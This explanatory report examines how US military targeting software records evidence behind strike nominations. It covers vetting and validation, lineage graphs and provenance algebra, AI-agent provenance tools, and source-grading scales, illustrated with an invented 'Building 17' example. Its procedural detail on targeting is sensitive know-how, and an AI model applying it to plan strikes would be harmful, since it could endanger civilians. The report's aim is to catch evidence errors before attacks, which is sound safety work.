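# Provenance records and evidence breakdowns in military targeting software

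## How a target nomination is built and reviewed

Military targeting software combines information about people, places and equipment and helps staff turn some of it into proposals for attack, called nominations. A person can write a nomination, software can generate one, or the two can share the work. Before a strike, intelligence analysts, lawyers, operations staff and a commander check the nomination. This report calls all of them reviewers.

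The case for a nomination rests on evidence items, such as a report from a human source, an intercepted signal, a satellite image, a database entry or the output of an image-recognition model. Provenance is the recorded origin and processing history of such data. An evidence record is a list, kept in software, of the items behind one nomination, with their sources, dates and grades. Such a record could help a reviewer stop a bad nomination before the strike, or it could be useful mainly to investigators afterwards. That depends a good deal on who looks at the evidence, when they look at it, and how much of it reaches the person who decides.

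### Building the nomination

Much of the US procedure is public. The main texts, both from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which is doctrine for all the services, and *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction on how to research and document a target. Newer versions replaced the instruction in 2022 and the doctrine in September 2024, so some forms and deadlines may have changed.

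The 2018 doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritization, analysis of the available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. Most of the work on evidence happens during target development.

A target nomination starts when someone identifies an entity that performs a function for the adversary. The entity can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization, or something virtual, such as a website or financial account. Analysts then fill in a fixed set of fields in stages. In the basic stage, they record the entity's name, identifier and location, and a code for its function. In the intermediate stage, they add a physical description, a fuller account of what the entity does, the parts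 it cannot work without, how an attack on it is expected to affect the adversary, and the sources. The entity then goes through a separate quality check and becomes a candidate target if it passes. The advanced stage, which adds aimpoints and other details for the attack, usually comes later.

The statement of function matters most. A warehouse is a target because of how the adversary uses it, and an aerial photograph may show the warehouse clearly without showing its use.

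These fields sit in the authoritative target database, the official store of facilities and their functions. In 2018 this was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which replicated across hundreds of nodes on several networks. A reviewer normally views its contents in an electronic target folder, a set of web pages about one entity. Software assembles the folder on request from the database and image repositories. The folder holds a summary, images and other supporting material, notes on neighboring facilities, the commander's objectives, and a section for related information such as source documents and earlier votes on the target.

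For facilities, a designated "responsible producer" controls the basic intelligence record, while the targeteer (the specialist who develops the target) writes fields such as the target's significance and function. A targeteer who notices an outdated facility entry generally has to send the producer a change request, but remains responsible for developing the target.

Each text field also carries a confidence level and a date. Analysts must choose the confidence level by hand; otherwise the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged." The date is labeled "Date of Last Information," but the Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as the date on which someone created or revised the remark. Rewording an old entry therefore gives it a new date, even if nobody has looked at the building for years. The date on which someone observed the fact may appear only in the underlying source.

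### Vetting, validation and approval

Vetting is the check on whether the intelligence is accurate. The joint force that wants the target sends a request to the intelligence agencies, by default the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Under the 2016 instruction they have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the request is "expedited," and a session should cover about 20 targets. They examine nine elements:

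- identification
- location
- function code
- description
- the fuller statement of function
- significance
- the elements within the target
- the expected effect on the adversary's system
- sourcing

An agency can concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. It must explain a nonconcurrence, and if it abstains, it must state that it lacks the expertise or the intelligence to judge. The joint force may not record a missing reply as an abstention, and whoever validates the target must be told that the agency did not reply. These rules are sensible because silence is easily mistaken for agreement. But each agency votes within its own intelligence discipline on whether the entity performs the function listed in the database, so none of the four votes is a joint judgment on how the evidence fits together.

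Vetting is also optional. In the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization or of dual (civilian and military) use, because vetting everything would swamp the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even after an unfavorable vote. The 2016 instruction also lets commanders skip vetting, but it advises against doing so and exempts only plainly military units, personnel and equipment as a class. Aftergood (2016), who reported the instruction's disclosure for the Federation of American Scientists, highlighted its bold-type warning that lapses of diligence in target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

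Leaving the choice to the commander can mean that the errors most in need of vetting don't get it, because a commander will often judge the risk of mischaracterization from the existing record. If the record wrongly lists a converted building as a barracks, nothing about it looks risky, so nobody asks for vetting.

A candidate becomes a target only after validation, which checks whether it is lawful and permitted. Operations staff confirm that the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire). A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated authority, typically a senior operations officer, decides. To meet the legal test, an object must, by its nature, location, purpose or use, make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military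 advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can meet this test while troops occupy it, but may stop meeting it if they leave.

So the legal answer depends on a fact recorded on a particular date, which the lawyer usually gets from the intelligence file. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, argues that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have exposed the error.

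Targets are validated twice, first for planning and later for engagement. When the authority validates a target for planning, the target goes on the joint target list or, if conditions apply, on the restricted target list. Military components and other organizations pick from the two lists and submit their choices, which staff combine into a draft prioritized list. The commander approves, rejects or changes the draft. If the expected harm to civilians or their property exceeds a theater's threshold, the decision moves to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

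Reviewers see less of the evidence as a nomination moves up the chain of command. Targeteers condense the folders into target briefs, and the top commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. Even a complete evidence record in the folder might not affect the final decision unless someone at a lower level has raised a doubt.

One safeguard against old evidence is the intelligence cut-off date that each joint force sets. Information no older than that date must support the stated function of every target on the force's lists. When a target no longer meets this requirement, staff must notify the validation authority and remove the target, which should then go through vetting and validation again before it returns. The protection this gives depends on the cut-off a command chooses and on whether its staff track when someone last observed the function, rather than when someone last edited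 the text.

The no-strike list names objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Staff are supposed to update it continuously, and a listed place can lose protection if the adversary uses it for military purposes. The list is incomplete by design, since some protected places, such as residential areas, do not all get their own database records. In 2018 the no-strike list and the target lists used the same database, the MIDB, so a single wrong function code could make a protected building look like a target and also keep it off the no-strike list.

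### Planned targets and targets found during operations

The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, in which planners know of the target beforehand and prepare an action against it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are already on a target list but were not due for attack in that cycle. Others are not on any list and have only just been detected by a sensor.

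For dynamic targets, the doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation still takes place, in the "target" step. The same general standards of diligence apply, but staff may describe the target in less detail before the strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can do most of the steps itself, with a much shorter approval process. In a crisis, forces may attack entities that nobody has vetted, so the 2016 instruction directs them to keep a standing list of sensitive entities to check against. For a target found the same day, this list and the no-strike list may be the only relevant records prepared in advance. The more detailed procedures are not public because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual that the US services share, has restricted distribution.

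According to former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), human reviewers check planned targets at least once more in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can refer anomalies to software that compares satellite images. A reviewer who has no older image to compare with the current one may find no anomaly to refer. Time is also a constraint, because software such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's core targeting platform, condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and human checking may not speed up to match.

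### Four questions about the evidence

A reviewer who opens an evidence record may be looking for the answer to any of four questions:

- Where did the data come from?
- How trustworthy is the source?
- How much did this item move the conclusion?
- What did nobody consider?

The record behind a target nomination can cover where a report came from, how reliable it is, and whether it affected the outcome. These are easy to confuse, and a record can cover one thoroughly while omitting another. A perfectly documented report may be false, and a detail from a reliable source may have made no difference to the outcome.

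The US target folder is most thorough about where its information came from. Sourcing is one of the nine elements of vetting, and material without a report number, such as drone video, must go into the folder so the vetting agencies can examine it. The folder covers trustworthiness only partly, because each confidence level applies to a whole remark, which may draw on several reports of very different quality.

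None of the nine elements records how much each source matters to the conclusion. A folder may cite ten sources for a conclusion that would fail without one of them, and the vetting form doesn't show this. Vetting records omissions only slightly better. An abstaining agency must say that it has no intelligence on the target. But when no agency reports a concern about nearby civilians, the database entry reads "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" (IC stands for intelligence community), which doesn't show whether agencies searched and found nothing or didn't search at all.

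Automation makes the gaps matter more. In an appendix on targeting software, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of weather data that passes from machine to machine. The person who finally uses the data may not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster reviewed it, and may make a risky decision based on inaccurate or expired information. Any other automated input could cause the same problem.

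### Review before a strike, investigation after it

The two uses of a record serve separate legal duties. Before an attack, those who plan it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. After it, states must investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security treats these duties as distinct, and a force can fail at the first and still carry out the second. Combat assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle, is separate from both. Staff use it to judge whether the weapon worked and whether to attack again.

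A reviewer may have 20 targets to consider in one session and needs to see a flaw while there is still time to act on it. An investigator has months and can follow every link, but needs the record as it stood on the day of the decision. The US database, as of 2016, did not guarantee that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as "not a historical archive" and tell commands to delete superseded target lists or store them offline. Software builds the target folder from live data, so unless a person or a program saved a copy, someone who opens the folder after a strike may see corrected entries that no reviewer saw.

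### Building 17

Building 17 is a running example, and it is invented. A targeting cell has nominated the building as a store belonging to an armed militia, on the strength of five evidence items:

- E1 is a nine-year-old entry in the target database, which gives the building's function as a militia store.
- E2 is a report from a human source, who says that the militia keeps supplies there.
- E3 is a report from a partner country's intelligence service. It repeats E2.
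- E4 is a recent signals hit, which places a device with links to the militia at or near the building.
- E5 is the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. It has labeled the building a storage site.

The folder lists E2 and E3 as separate items. The nomination has reached its reviewers, and nobody has yet approved a strike.

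## Lineage graphs for target nominations

The folder for Building 17 lists E2 and E3 as separate items, although both trace back to the same person. A lineage graph links each item to the data, steps and people that produced it, so software can trace E2 and E3 to their shared source. The method comes from database research and scientific computing, as does most of what researchers know about how well it works.

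### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a widely used vocabulary for such graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a report, an image or a building.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Writing a report is an activity, and so is running a program.
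- An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Links in the graph run from a result back to its origins. "Used" links an activity to its input, and "was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it. "Was derived from" links an entity directly to an earlier entity that affected it. Other relations link agents to their work, or an agent to another on whose behalf it acted.

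A lineage graph needs a separate link for derivation because an activity can use something that doesn't influence its result. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an analyst may open forty reports while drafting a nomination and rely on only two. Software that logs opened files records all forty as used, so someone still has to identify the two that the nomination derives from.

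### The graph for Building 17

An analyst or a program could draw the graph by starting at the conclusion and working backward:

1. Create an entity N for the statement "Building 17 is a militia store." The activity "draft nomination" generated N, and the targeting cell is the responsible agent.
2. Link the drafting activity to E1, E2, E3, E4 and E5 with "used." If the cell relied on all five, link N to each of them with "was derived from" as well.
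3. Trace E1 to the data entry that generated it nine years ago and to the office that made the entry. Nobody recorded what that office had looked at, so the branch ends there.
4. Trace E2 to the officer who wrote up a conversation with the human source. The write-up used an entity S, the source's statement.
5. Trace E3 to the partner service's own write-up. It also used S, because the partner was in touch with the same source.
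6. Trace E4 to a processing run that used a raw intercept and estimated the device's position.
7. Trace E5 to a run of the image classifier, which used one satellite image and one version of the model. The classifier is a software agent acting on behalf of the unit that ran it.

The paths from E2 and E3 now meet at S. To detect a common origin, software collects everything upstream of each item and looks for overlaps. This check matters because two reports corroborate each other only if they don't come from the same original. *Provenance Capture and Use* (Allen, Seligman et al., 2010), a guide from the US research organization MITRE that draws on defense and homeland security projects, gives the check as one reason to keep provenance.

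An overlap still needs interpretation, because two items will often share some ancestor, such as a street map. Software that flagged every shared node would overwhelm the reviewer with warnings. The overlap at S matters because both reports take their central claim from it. PROV has a "primary source" type of derivation that could mark such a node.

A reviewer can also trace the graph from a source to the conclusions that depend on it. If the human source turns out to be a fabricator, the reviewer can start at S and find everything that relied on it, including nominations for other buildings. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes an interactive version, in which the user refutes one element of the graph and sees which downstream conclusions lose their support. A related paper, *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020), presents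 a provenance browser that catalogs the sources and classes of source behind a conclusion, and demonstrates it on a simplified, fictional intelligence exercise. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works on a clean graph, which is easier to handle than the records of a real headquarters.

### Where, why and how

A reviewer who knows that E1 to E5 all lead to N still doesn't know how they combine. The conclusion might need all five items, or any one of them might be enough. Database researchers use the term how-provenance for a description of how pieces of source data combined to produce a result. It was a later addition to two notions that *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the place in the source data that a value came from.

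*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the differences with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query finds the agencies that offer boat trips. The result includes BayTours, which has two boat trips.

- The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell, the phone field of the agency record.
- The why-provenance of the answer is two sets of records: the agency record with one boat trip, and the agency record with the other. Each set is enough by itself to put BayTours in the answer.

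A plain list of contributing records would hold all three records and hide the fact that either trip could go.

For Building 17, the where-provenance of the words "militia store" in the folder's summary might be the function field of E1. The reviewer would then know that the phrase is nine years old, even though it appears at the top of a new document. The why-provenance would list each combination of evidence that could support the conclusion on its own.

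These answers depend partly on how the query was written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same results can have different why-provenance, because one of them uses records the result doesn't need. The smallest sets of records sufficient to produce the result are the same for both queries, so they are safer to display.

### Provenance polynomials

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) gave how-provenance an algebra in *Provenance Semirings*. Each source record gets a symbol. Multiplication means the result needed both records, and addition means there were alternative ways to reach it. The resulting expression is a polynomial that follows the rules of school algebra, except that subtraction isn't allowed.

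"Provenance Semirings" gives an example of two query results that have the same why-provenance, because records r and s contributed to both. The polynomial for the first result is 2r² + rs, which means it can be derived in three ways, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s once each. The polynomial for the second is 2s² + rs. If r proves false, a user can replace it with zero. The first polynomial then becomes 0 and the second becomes 2s², which shows that only the second result still has support. A list of contributors would not show this difference.

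The same method exposes the source behind E2 and E3. Let s stand for the human source's statement, a for the steps that turned it into E2, and b for the steps that turned it into E3. Each report needs the statement and its own reporting chain, so:

E2 = s·a

E3 = s·b

Either report would support the claim that the militia keeps supplies in the building. Their joint support is therefore the sum:

s·a + s·b = s·(a + b)

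The factor s multiplies everything inside the brackets, so if the source lied, s is zero and neither report provides any support. The second report does protect against the officer who wrote E2 mishearing the source, since a would then be zero but s·b would remain.

Even that protection disappears if the partner copied E2. Then b consists of a and a copying step c, and the expression becomes s·a·(1 + c). An error in a invalidates both reports. If the symbols can only be true or false, the expression reduces to s·a, so E3 adds no support.

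The expression can include the other items once the cell states its rule for reaching the conclusion. Suppose the cell accepts the database entry alone, the human source's claim alone, or the signals hit and the classifier's label together. If d is the entry, g the signals hit and m the label, the support for N is d + s·(a + b) + g·m. The five listed items therefore provide three separate lines of support.

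| What the reviewer rejects | What remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | d + s·(a + b) + g·m |
| The officer's write-up in E2 | d + s·b + g·m |
| The human source's statement | d + g·m |
| The statement and the nine-year-old entry | g·m |

In the last row, the case for a strike is that a militia-linked device was at or near a building that looks like a storage site, and a reviewer might well look no further.

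Green and colleagues also proved that a system can compute the polynomial once and then evaluate it with different kinds of values, such as true or false, or the number of copies of each record. For probabilities, the symbols have to stand for events, because putting plain numbers into the sum would count s twice and inflate any score built from it.

The algebra covers queries that select, combine and merge records. Its use in targeting is limited because it has no operation for evidence against a conclusion and assumes a known rule for combining the inputs, which analysts rarely have. Five weak reports may persuade them when no single report would, but no one can derive that judgment from a database query. The rule for Building 17 is an assumption, and a different rule would change the table. But s would remain a common factor of E2 and E3 under any rule, so detecting common origin is the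 more reliable use of the method.

A lineage graph doesn't establish how much to believe a target nomination. Chapman, Blaustein and Elsaesser argue in *Provenance-based Belief* that assessing trust from provenance alone is inadequate for rigorous decisions. They treat the graph as a causal structure and compute belief using accuracy assessments that someone must supply separately for each source and processing step.

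### Levels of detail

Software can record provenance for a whole dataset, a single record or a single property of a record. A dataset-level link would show only that E1 came from the target database, which the reviewer already knows. A record-level link would identify the entry and the office that last edited it. A property-level link would give the origin of each field, which can reveal old information in a recently edited record. For example, if someone corrected Building 17's coordinates last month, the record looks recent, but its function field is still based on a nine-year-old observation.

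Individual records are harder to trace than whole datasets. Allen and colleagues describe a program that turns radar reports into a database of vehicle tracks. Another system can record from outside that the reports went in and the database came out, but not that track 15 came from reports 3, 11 and 94. To capture that link, engineers have to change the program itself, which is expensive and sometimes impossible because the owner lacks the source code.

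### Two dates for each fact

PROV has optional fields for the times when an entity was generated and used. The generation time is when the entity was complete, which for a database entry is the date of entry. PROV leaves it to users to add an attribute for the date of information, when somebody observed the fact. Without that attribute, a PROV graph can have the same weakness as the US database field whose "last information" date changes when an analyst rewords a remark.

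Suppose a clerk reworded E1 last spring. PROV would treat the new wording as a separate entity, linked to the old one as a revision. The new version's entry date would be last spring, but its information date would still be nine years ago. A reviewer could then check how old the information is, and an investigator could check which version the database held on the day of approval. Both checks require a system that stores each version with both dates and never overwrites an earlier version.

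The building changes too. W3C's guide to the model treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as different entities because their fixed aspects differ. By the same logic, "Building 17 nine years ago" and "Building 17 today" are two entities for one place. The nomination needs a statement about the building today, but E1 supports one about the building nine years ago, and a graph with a single node for the building hides that difference.

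### The cost of storage and queries

Measurements of provenance overhead are scarce. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, give a figure of about 30% for graph provenance in ORCHESTRA, a system that lets groups share and update each other's databases. They cite a 2017 talk, *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, by Tannen, one of the inventors of provenance polynomials. A targeting platform that combines video, intercepts and text has a different workload, so the figure is only a rough guide.

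Allen and colleagues describe the overhead of recording provenance qualitatively. Sending the records over a network adds delay. When a system repeats a small process many times, the graph can also grow larger than the data it describes. For example, a step that repeats 1,000 times produces a chain of 1,000 nearly identical links. Allen and colleagues suggest collapsing such loops into one node. When in doubt, they prefer to capture too much and summarize later, because missing links lead to dead ends in the graph.

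*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a workflow with dozens of program calls and searches over thousands of documents produces a graph that is hard to query within tight time limits. One proposed remedy is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. In targeting, this could fail in the same way as optional vetting. The data entry behind E1 was a routine, low-risk action when someone typed it, and it became critical only when a targeting cell used it.

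### Where capture fails

Allen and colleagues warn that "provenance graphs are rarely complete." Some gaps are obvious to a reviewer. Others make weak evidence look stronger.

Manual copying is the oldest problem. Buneman, Khanna and Tan observed in their talk *Data Provenance* (2001) that people typically lose provenance when they copy, transcribe or transform databases. An analyst who retypes a sentence from E2 into a briefing keeps the claim but loses its link to E2. Many systems have offered a "source" field for people to fill in by hand. In the government systems that Allen and colleagues examined, users often left this field blank. When they did fill it in, some named the original source and others the most recent document, and the entry traced the information back one step at most. E3's source field would probably read "partner service," which is accurate but omits S.

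Information can also be lost without anyone copying anything. A converter between two systems with different formats may drop a field, while the graph may show the same data on both sides. If that field held the word "unconfirmed" or "nearby," the meaning has changed. Engineers can fix this by recording each conversion as a separate activity, but they first have to know that the conversion happens.

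Merging records can introduce a different error. Targeting databases often hold several records for one place, and software or analysts combine those that seem to match. If Building 17 stands next to a similar warehouse, a wrong match could attach the warehouse's reports to it. Each of those reports would have an accurate history but concern the wrong building. With PROV, a system can keep the original records as separate entities and link them as alternate descriptions of one thing. A reviewer can then inspect the match and undo it, which isn't possible if the system keeps only the merged record.

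Some systems export little or no provenance. Allen and colleagues call this black-box reporting, where a complex process appears in the graph as one step with an input and an output. Technical limits can cause it, and so can a partner's wish to protect its sources and methods. Intelligence sharing gives partners this motive, which weakens common-origin detection where reviewers need it most. If the partner service won't reveal its source, the path from E3 ends at the partner's name. E2 and E3 then look independent in the graph, even if they share a source. Software should therefore distinguish "no common origin" from "origin unknown," so that a reviewer who sees E3 marked as unknown has a reason to call the partner.

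Even a detailed record may be false. Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2017) point out that the parties who report provenance may misreport it in their own interest, for instance to justify poor performance. They propose checking each party's claims against those of others. PROV supports such checks because it can treat a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own origin, so a reviewer can see that the only account of E3's history came from the service that wrote E3. Protecting the record from later changes is a separate problem.

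The last gap is evidence that nobody used. Suppose an image archive holds a photograph from last month that shows families going in and out of Building 17, and nobody in the targeting cell opened it. No activity used the photograph, so it has no link to N. The graph can record the cell's work completely and accurately and still lack the one item that would have stopped the nomination. A query over the graph won't find the photograph, but a separate search of the archive by location and date might.

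### Provenance for AI agents

These problems grow when part of the work falls to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps. An agent might search the databases for Building 17, call the classifier and draft the case for the nomination. Its choices vary from run to run, so a diagram of the intended process doesn't show what the agent did for this nomination.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to cover AI agents. Their model adds nodes for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a language model, the prompt and the response, and connects them to the ordinary data in the same graph. They tried it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing. For each printed layer, sensor data feeds a physics model, and an agent that uses GPT-4o picks the next control setting. Each decision influences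 the next, so one error can spread through the whole part.

The test consisted of five example queries. One traced a decision back to the first sensor data, and another retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. A third started from a faulty decision and searched backward for the cause and forward for the damage. The graph supported all five, which shows that the data model can hold the necessary links. Souza and colleagues did not measure what share of the links were correct or how much recording them slowed the system. The live data connection to the real printer was still under development.

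*NovaFabric* (2026) argues that common tools for tracking data pipelines are too coarse, because they record whole jobs and datasets, while an auditor needs a record of each model call and tool call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an eight-stage record that runs from source data to the effects of an action and the feedback on it. Its fields include where an instruction came from, who adopted the recommendation and what chance they had to override it. With these fields, the lineage graph for a target nomination would cover the reviewers as well as the evidence.

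Because a complete log of an agent's steps is hard to read, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system, described in *LEDGER*, that traces a claim back to its support. Ordinary software uses fixed rules to copy the agent's messages, commands and results into the bottom layer. A language-model agent then groups these records into pieces of work and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by." The reviewer can open the original records under any link.

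LEDGER was tried on two sessions of a coding agent running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned air-quality data and reported the daily pattern of pollution. The graph traced the reported pattern back through the plot and tables to the script, including a failed first run and the repair that followed. In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and its final message reported one passing test run. The graph showed that an earlier run had checked the main function and a later one had checked a fix for missing inputs. A reviewer could therefore see what the tests covered as well as that they passed.

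Neither case study measured whether people find more errors with LEDGER than without it. Kim and colleagues also warn that the groupings and links made by the model can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. If a targeting system worked this way, a model would have made the "supports" link between E4 and the nomination, so the reviewer would need to check it too. They would have to open the signals report to see that it only places a device at or near the building.

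*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between two views of an agent's run, one recording what influenced the output and the other recording what evidence supports it. A false item in the agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey marks a link as only a candidate when the record shows that content flowed from a source into a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim. None of the benchmarks it catalogs tests the complete provenance chain, so a military buyer has no ready-made test of how many links a product misses or wrongly adds.

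## Grading sources and reports

A reviewer can trace E2 to its source in a lineage graph and still not know whether to believe E2. To help with this, intelligence services have long attached a two-character grade to each report, using a system still often called the Admiralty code. Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source analysts, traces the system to the British Director of Naval Intelligence in 1939. NATO includes it in its doctrine, and Wikipedia's *Admiralty code* also lists the members of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) as users.

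### The two scales

The letter grades the source and the number grades the information. In the US Army's 1971 wording, which calls the second scale "accuracy," the levels are:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
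| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grader chooses the letter mainly by how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. For the number, the grader compares the report with all other available information and judges how likely the reported fact is. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, distinguishes this from whether the source reported accurately. An honest source may accurately repeat a lie he was told, and the report would still deserve a low grade for its content.

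The grader is meant to rate the source and the report separately. A completely reliable source may pass on a doubtful rumor (A4), and a source with a poor record may report something that other sources confirm (D1).

F and 6 mean that the grader could not judge, not that the source or report is the worst on the scale. A new source therefore starts at F, however good he later proves to be. The default confidence level in the US target database has the same wording as grade 6, so a reviewer can't tell whether an analyst tried to judge the remark or skipped the field.

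### Grades for Building 17

The targeting cell might grade its five items like this, before anyone has traced E3 to the same person as E2:

| Item | Grade | Statement that the grade applies to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, database entry | B2 | The building was a militia store nine years ago | The office that made the entry is usually right, and the entry fitted other reports at the time |
| E2, human source | B3 | The militia keeps supplies there | The source has a good record, but the cell has no independent support for the claim |
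| E3, partner report | F3 | The militia keeps supplies there | The partner service hasn't named its source |
| E4, signals hit | A2 | A militia-linked device was at or near the building | The sensor works well, but the position is an estimate |
| E5, classifier label | F3 | The building is a storage site | Nobody in the cell knows the model's error rate for such buildings |

Two of the five items in this table come from sources that the cell can't assess, and none is graded 1. Both facts are good reasons for a reviewer to ask questions.

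The best grade, though, belongs to E4, which is weak evidence of how anyone uses the building. Its A2 applies to a statement about a device. The Army's field manual told analysts to judge whether information was pertinent as well as reliable and accurate, but the two-character code doesn't cover pertinence. If the folder showed the grades without the third column, a reviewer could easily mistake E4 for the strongest evidence that the building is a store.

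The code also doesn't include a date. E1 received its B2 nine years ago, and the grade would look the same if someone had checked the building last week.

The classifier fits the letter scale poorly because its record is an error rate that someone has to measure, not a history built up over years like a human source's. That rate may hold for warehouses in one region but not in another, and it may change with a new version of the model.

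Grading can also lead reviewers to count evidence twice, because graders consider everything else they know when they choose the number. Suppose the cell raises E5 from 3 to 2 because E1, the nine-year-old entry, already describes the building as a store. A reviewer who then treats E1 and E5 as separate support for the nomination counts E1 twice.

### Experiments with officers

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades staff assigned during a US Army field exercise with the Tactical Operations System, an early computer system for battlefield information. According to Samet's summary of their results, many reports had no grades. Of the grades staff did assign, 74% were B2, and A1 and B2 together made up 80%. Matching pairs (A1, B2 and so on to F6) made up 87%.

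If staff had used the two scales separately, one would expect more mixed grades. A grade that three in four reports share also barely helps a reviewer sort them. But the exercise may have exaggerated the pattern. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) note in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that the scripts for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so staff may have had few chances to give a good source's report a bad number.

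In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared the grades of officers on an intelligence course with the school's official answers. The officers' grades differed from the official answers roughly one time in seven on reliability and about half the time on accuracy.

Samet then tested how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. Of these, 21 had used the scales before. The captains did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart.

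In one task, the captains read that the enemy would attack one of two camps. One report pointed to each camp, and one had the better letter while the other had the better number. The captains were told to assume that both grades were correct. Across 100 such pairs, they chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. So they relied more on the number, and officers in the follow-up study also disagreed with their school more often about the number than about the letter.

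Another task tested whether the captains treated the two scales as independent. A computer fault had supposedly deleted half of each grade, and they had to estimate the missing half. Ten of the 37 treated the remaining half as no clue to the missing one, as the field manual implied. The other 27 expected the levels to match, so that a report from a C source would most likely be rated 3.

The 27 were not obviously wrong. Samet calls their view reasonable, because when a grader knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But if the grader therefore gives every report from a B source a 2, the number adds no information for the reviewer beyond the letter.

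The captains also estimated the probability that a graded report was true. Their average estimates were 0.96 for A1, 0.81 for B2 and 0.60 for C3. A one-level drop in the number grade lowered the estimate by about 0.15, and a one-level drop in the letter grade lowered it by about 0.07.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades. The average rank correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed much less on what the grades meant. Estimates for "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 when the grade appeared alone. The highest estimate for a "not usually reliable" source was 0.70.

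These averages show how much a common origin can inflate a report's apparent probability. E2 is graded B3, which the captains gave an average probability of 0.67. If a grader takes E3 as confirmation and raises E2 to B1, the average becomes 0.92, although the human source has said nothing new. Samet raises a related doubt about grade 1, because several sources may confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable story.

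The results are limited because the captains judged only the grades, while a reviewer can also read the report and look at the pictures. Samet also dropped 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent, so the remaining 37 may be more consistent than officers in general.

### Replacing the grades with numbers

Samet proposed replacing the two scales with a single estimate of how likely a report is to be true, based on all available information. Commands would still keep each source's track record, perhaps separately for different subjects, and use it to manage collection. Of the 37 captains, 24 said they couldn't truly make the two judgments independently, and 21 favored a single scale. If the Army designed one, 29 wanted it to include numbers, with or without words.

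Samet cites NATO analysts who argued in 1970 that numbers would be equally clear in every language and would work with computers. Irwin and Mandel's *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019) argues that the standard grading methods hide the subjectivity of the judgment instead of guiding it. It recommends numerical probabilities, more contact between collectors and analysts, and periodic re-evaluation. For Building 17, re-evaluation might matter more than the scale, since E1's main problem is that nobody has looked at it again.

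A precise number can still be wrong. Samet warned that it might be hard to train graders so that, of the reports they rate as 70% likely to be true, 70% actually are. Checking their ratings requires finding out afterwards which reports were true, which is often difficult in a war.

A single number would also hide the reason for the doubt. If E2 were rated 60%, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the grader distrusts the source or the story conflicts with other evidence. In the first case, the reviewer should call the officer who handles the source. In the second, a new photograph might help more.

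Double counting would get worse if software combined the ratings. Each rating already reflects the other reports, so a program that treated five ratings as independent would count some evidence several times. It would need a measure of what each report adds by itself, such as a likelihood ratio.

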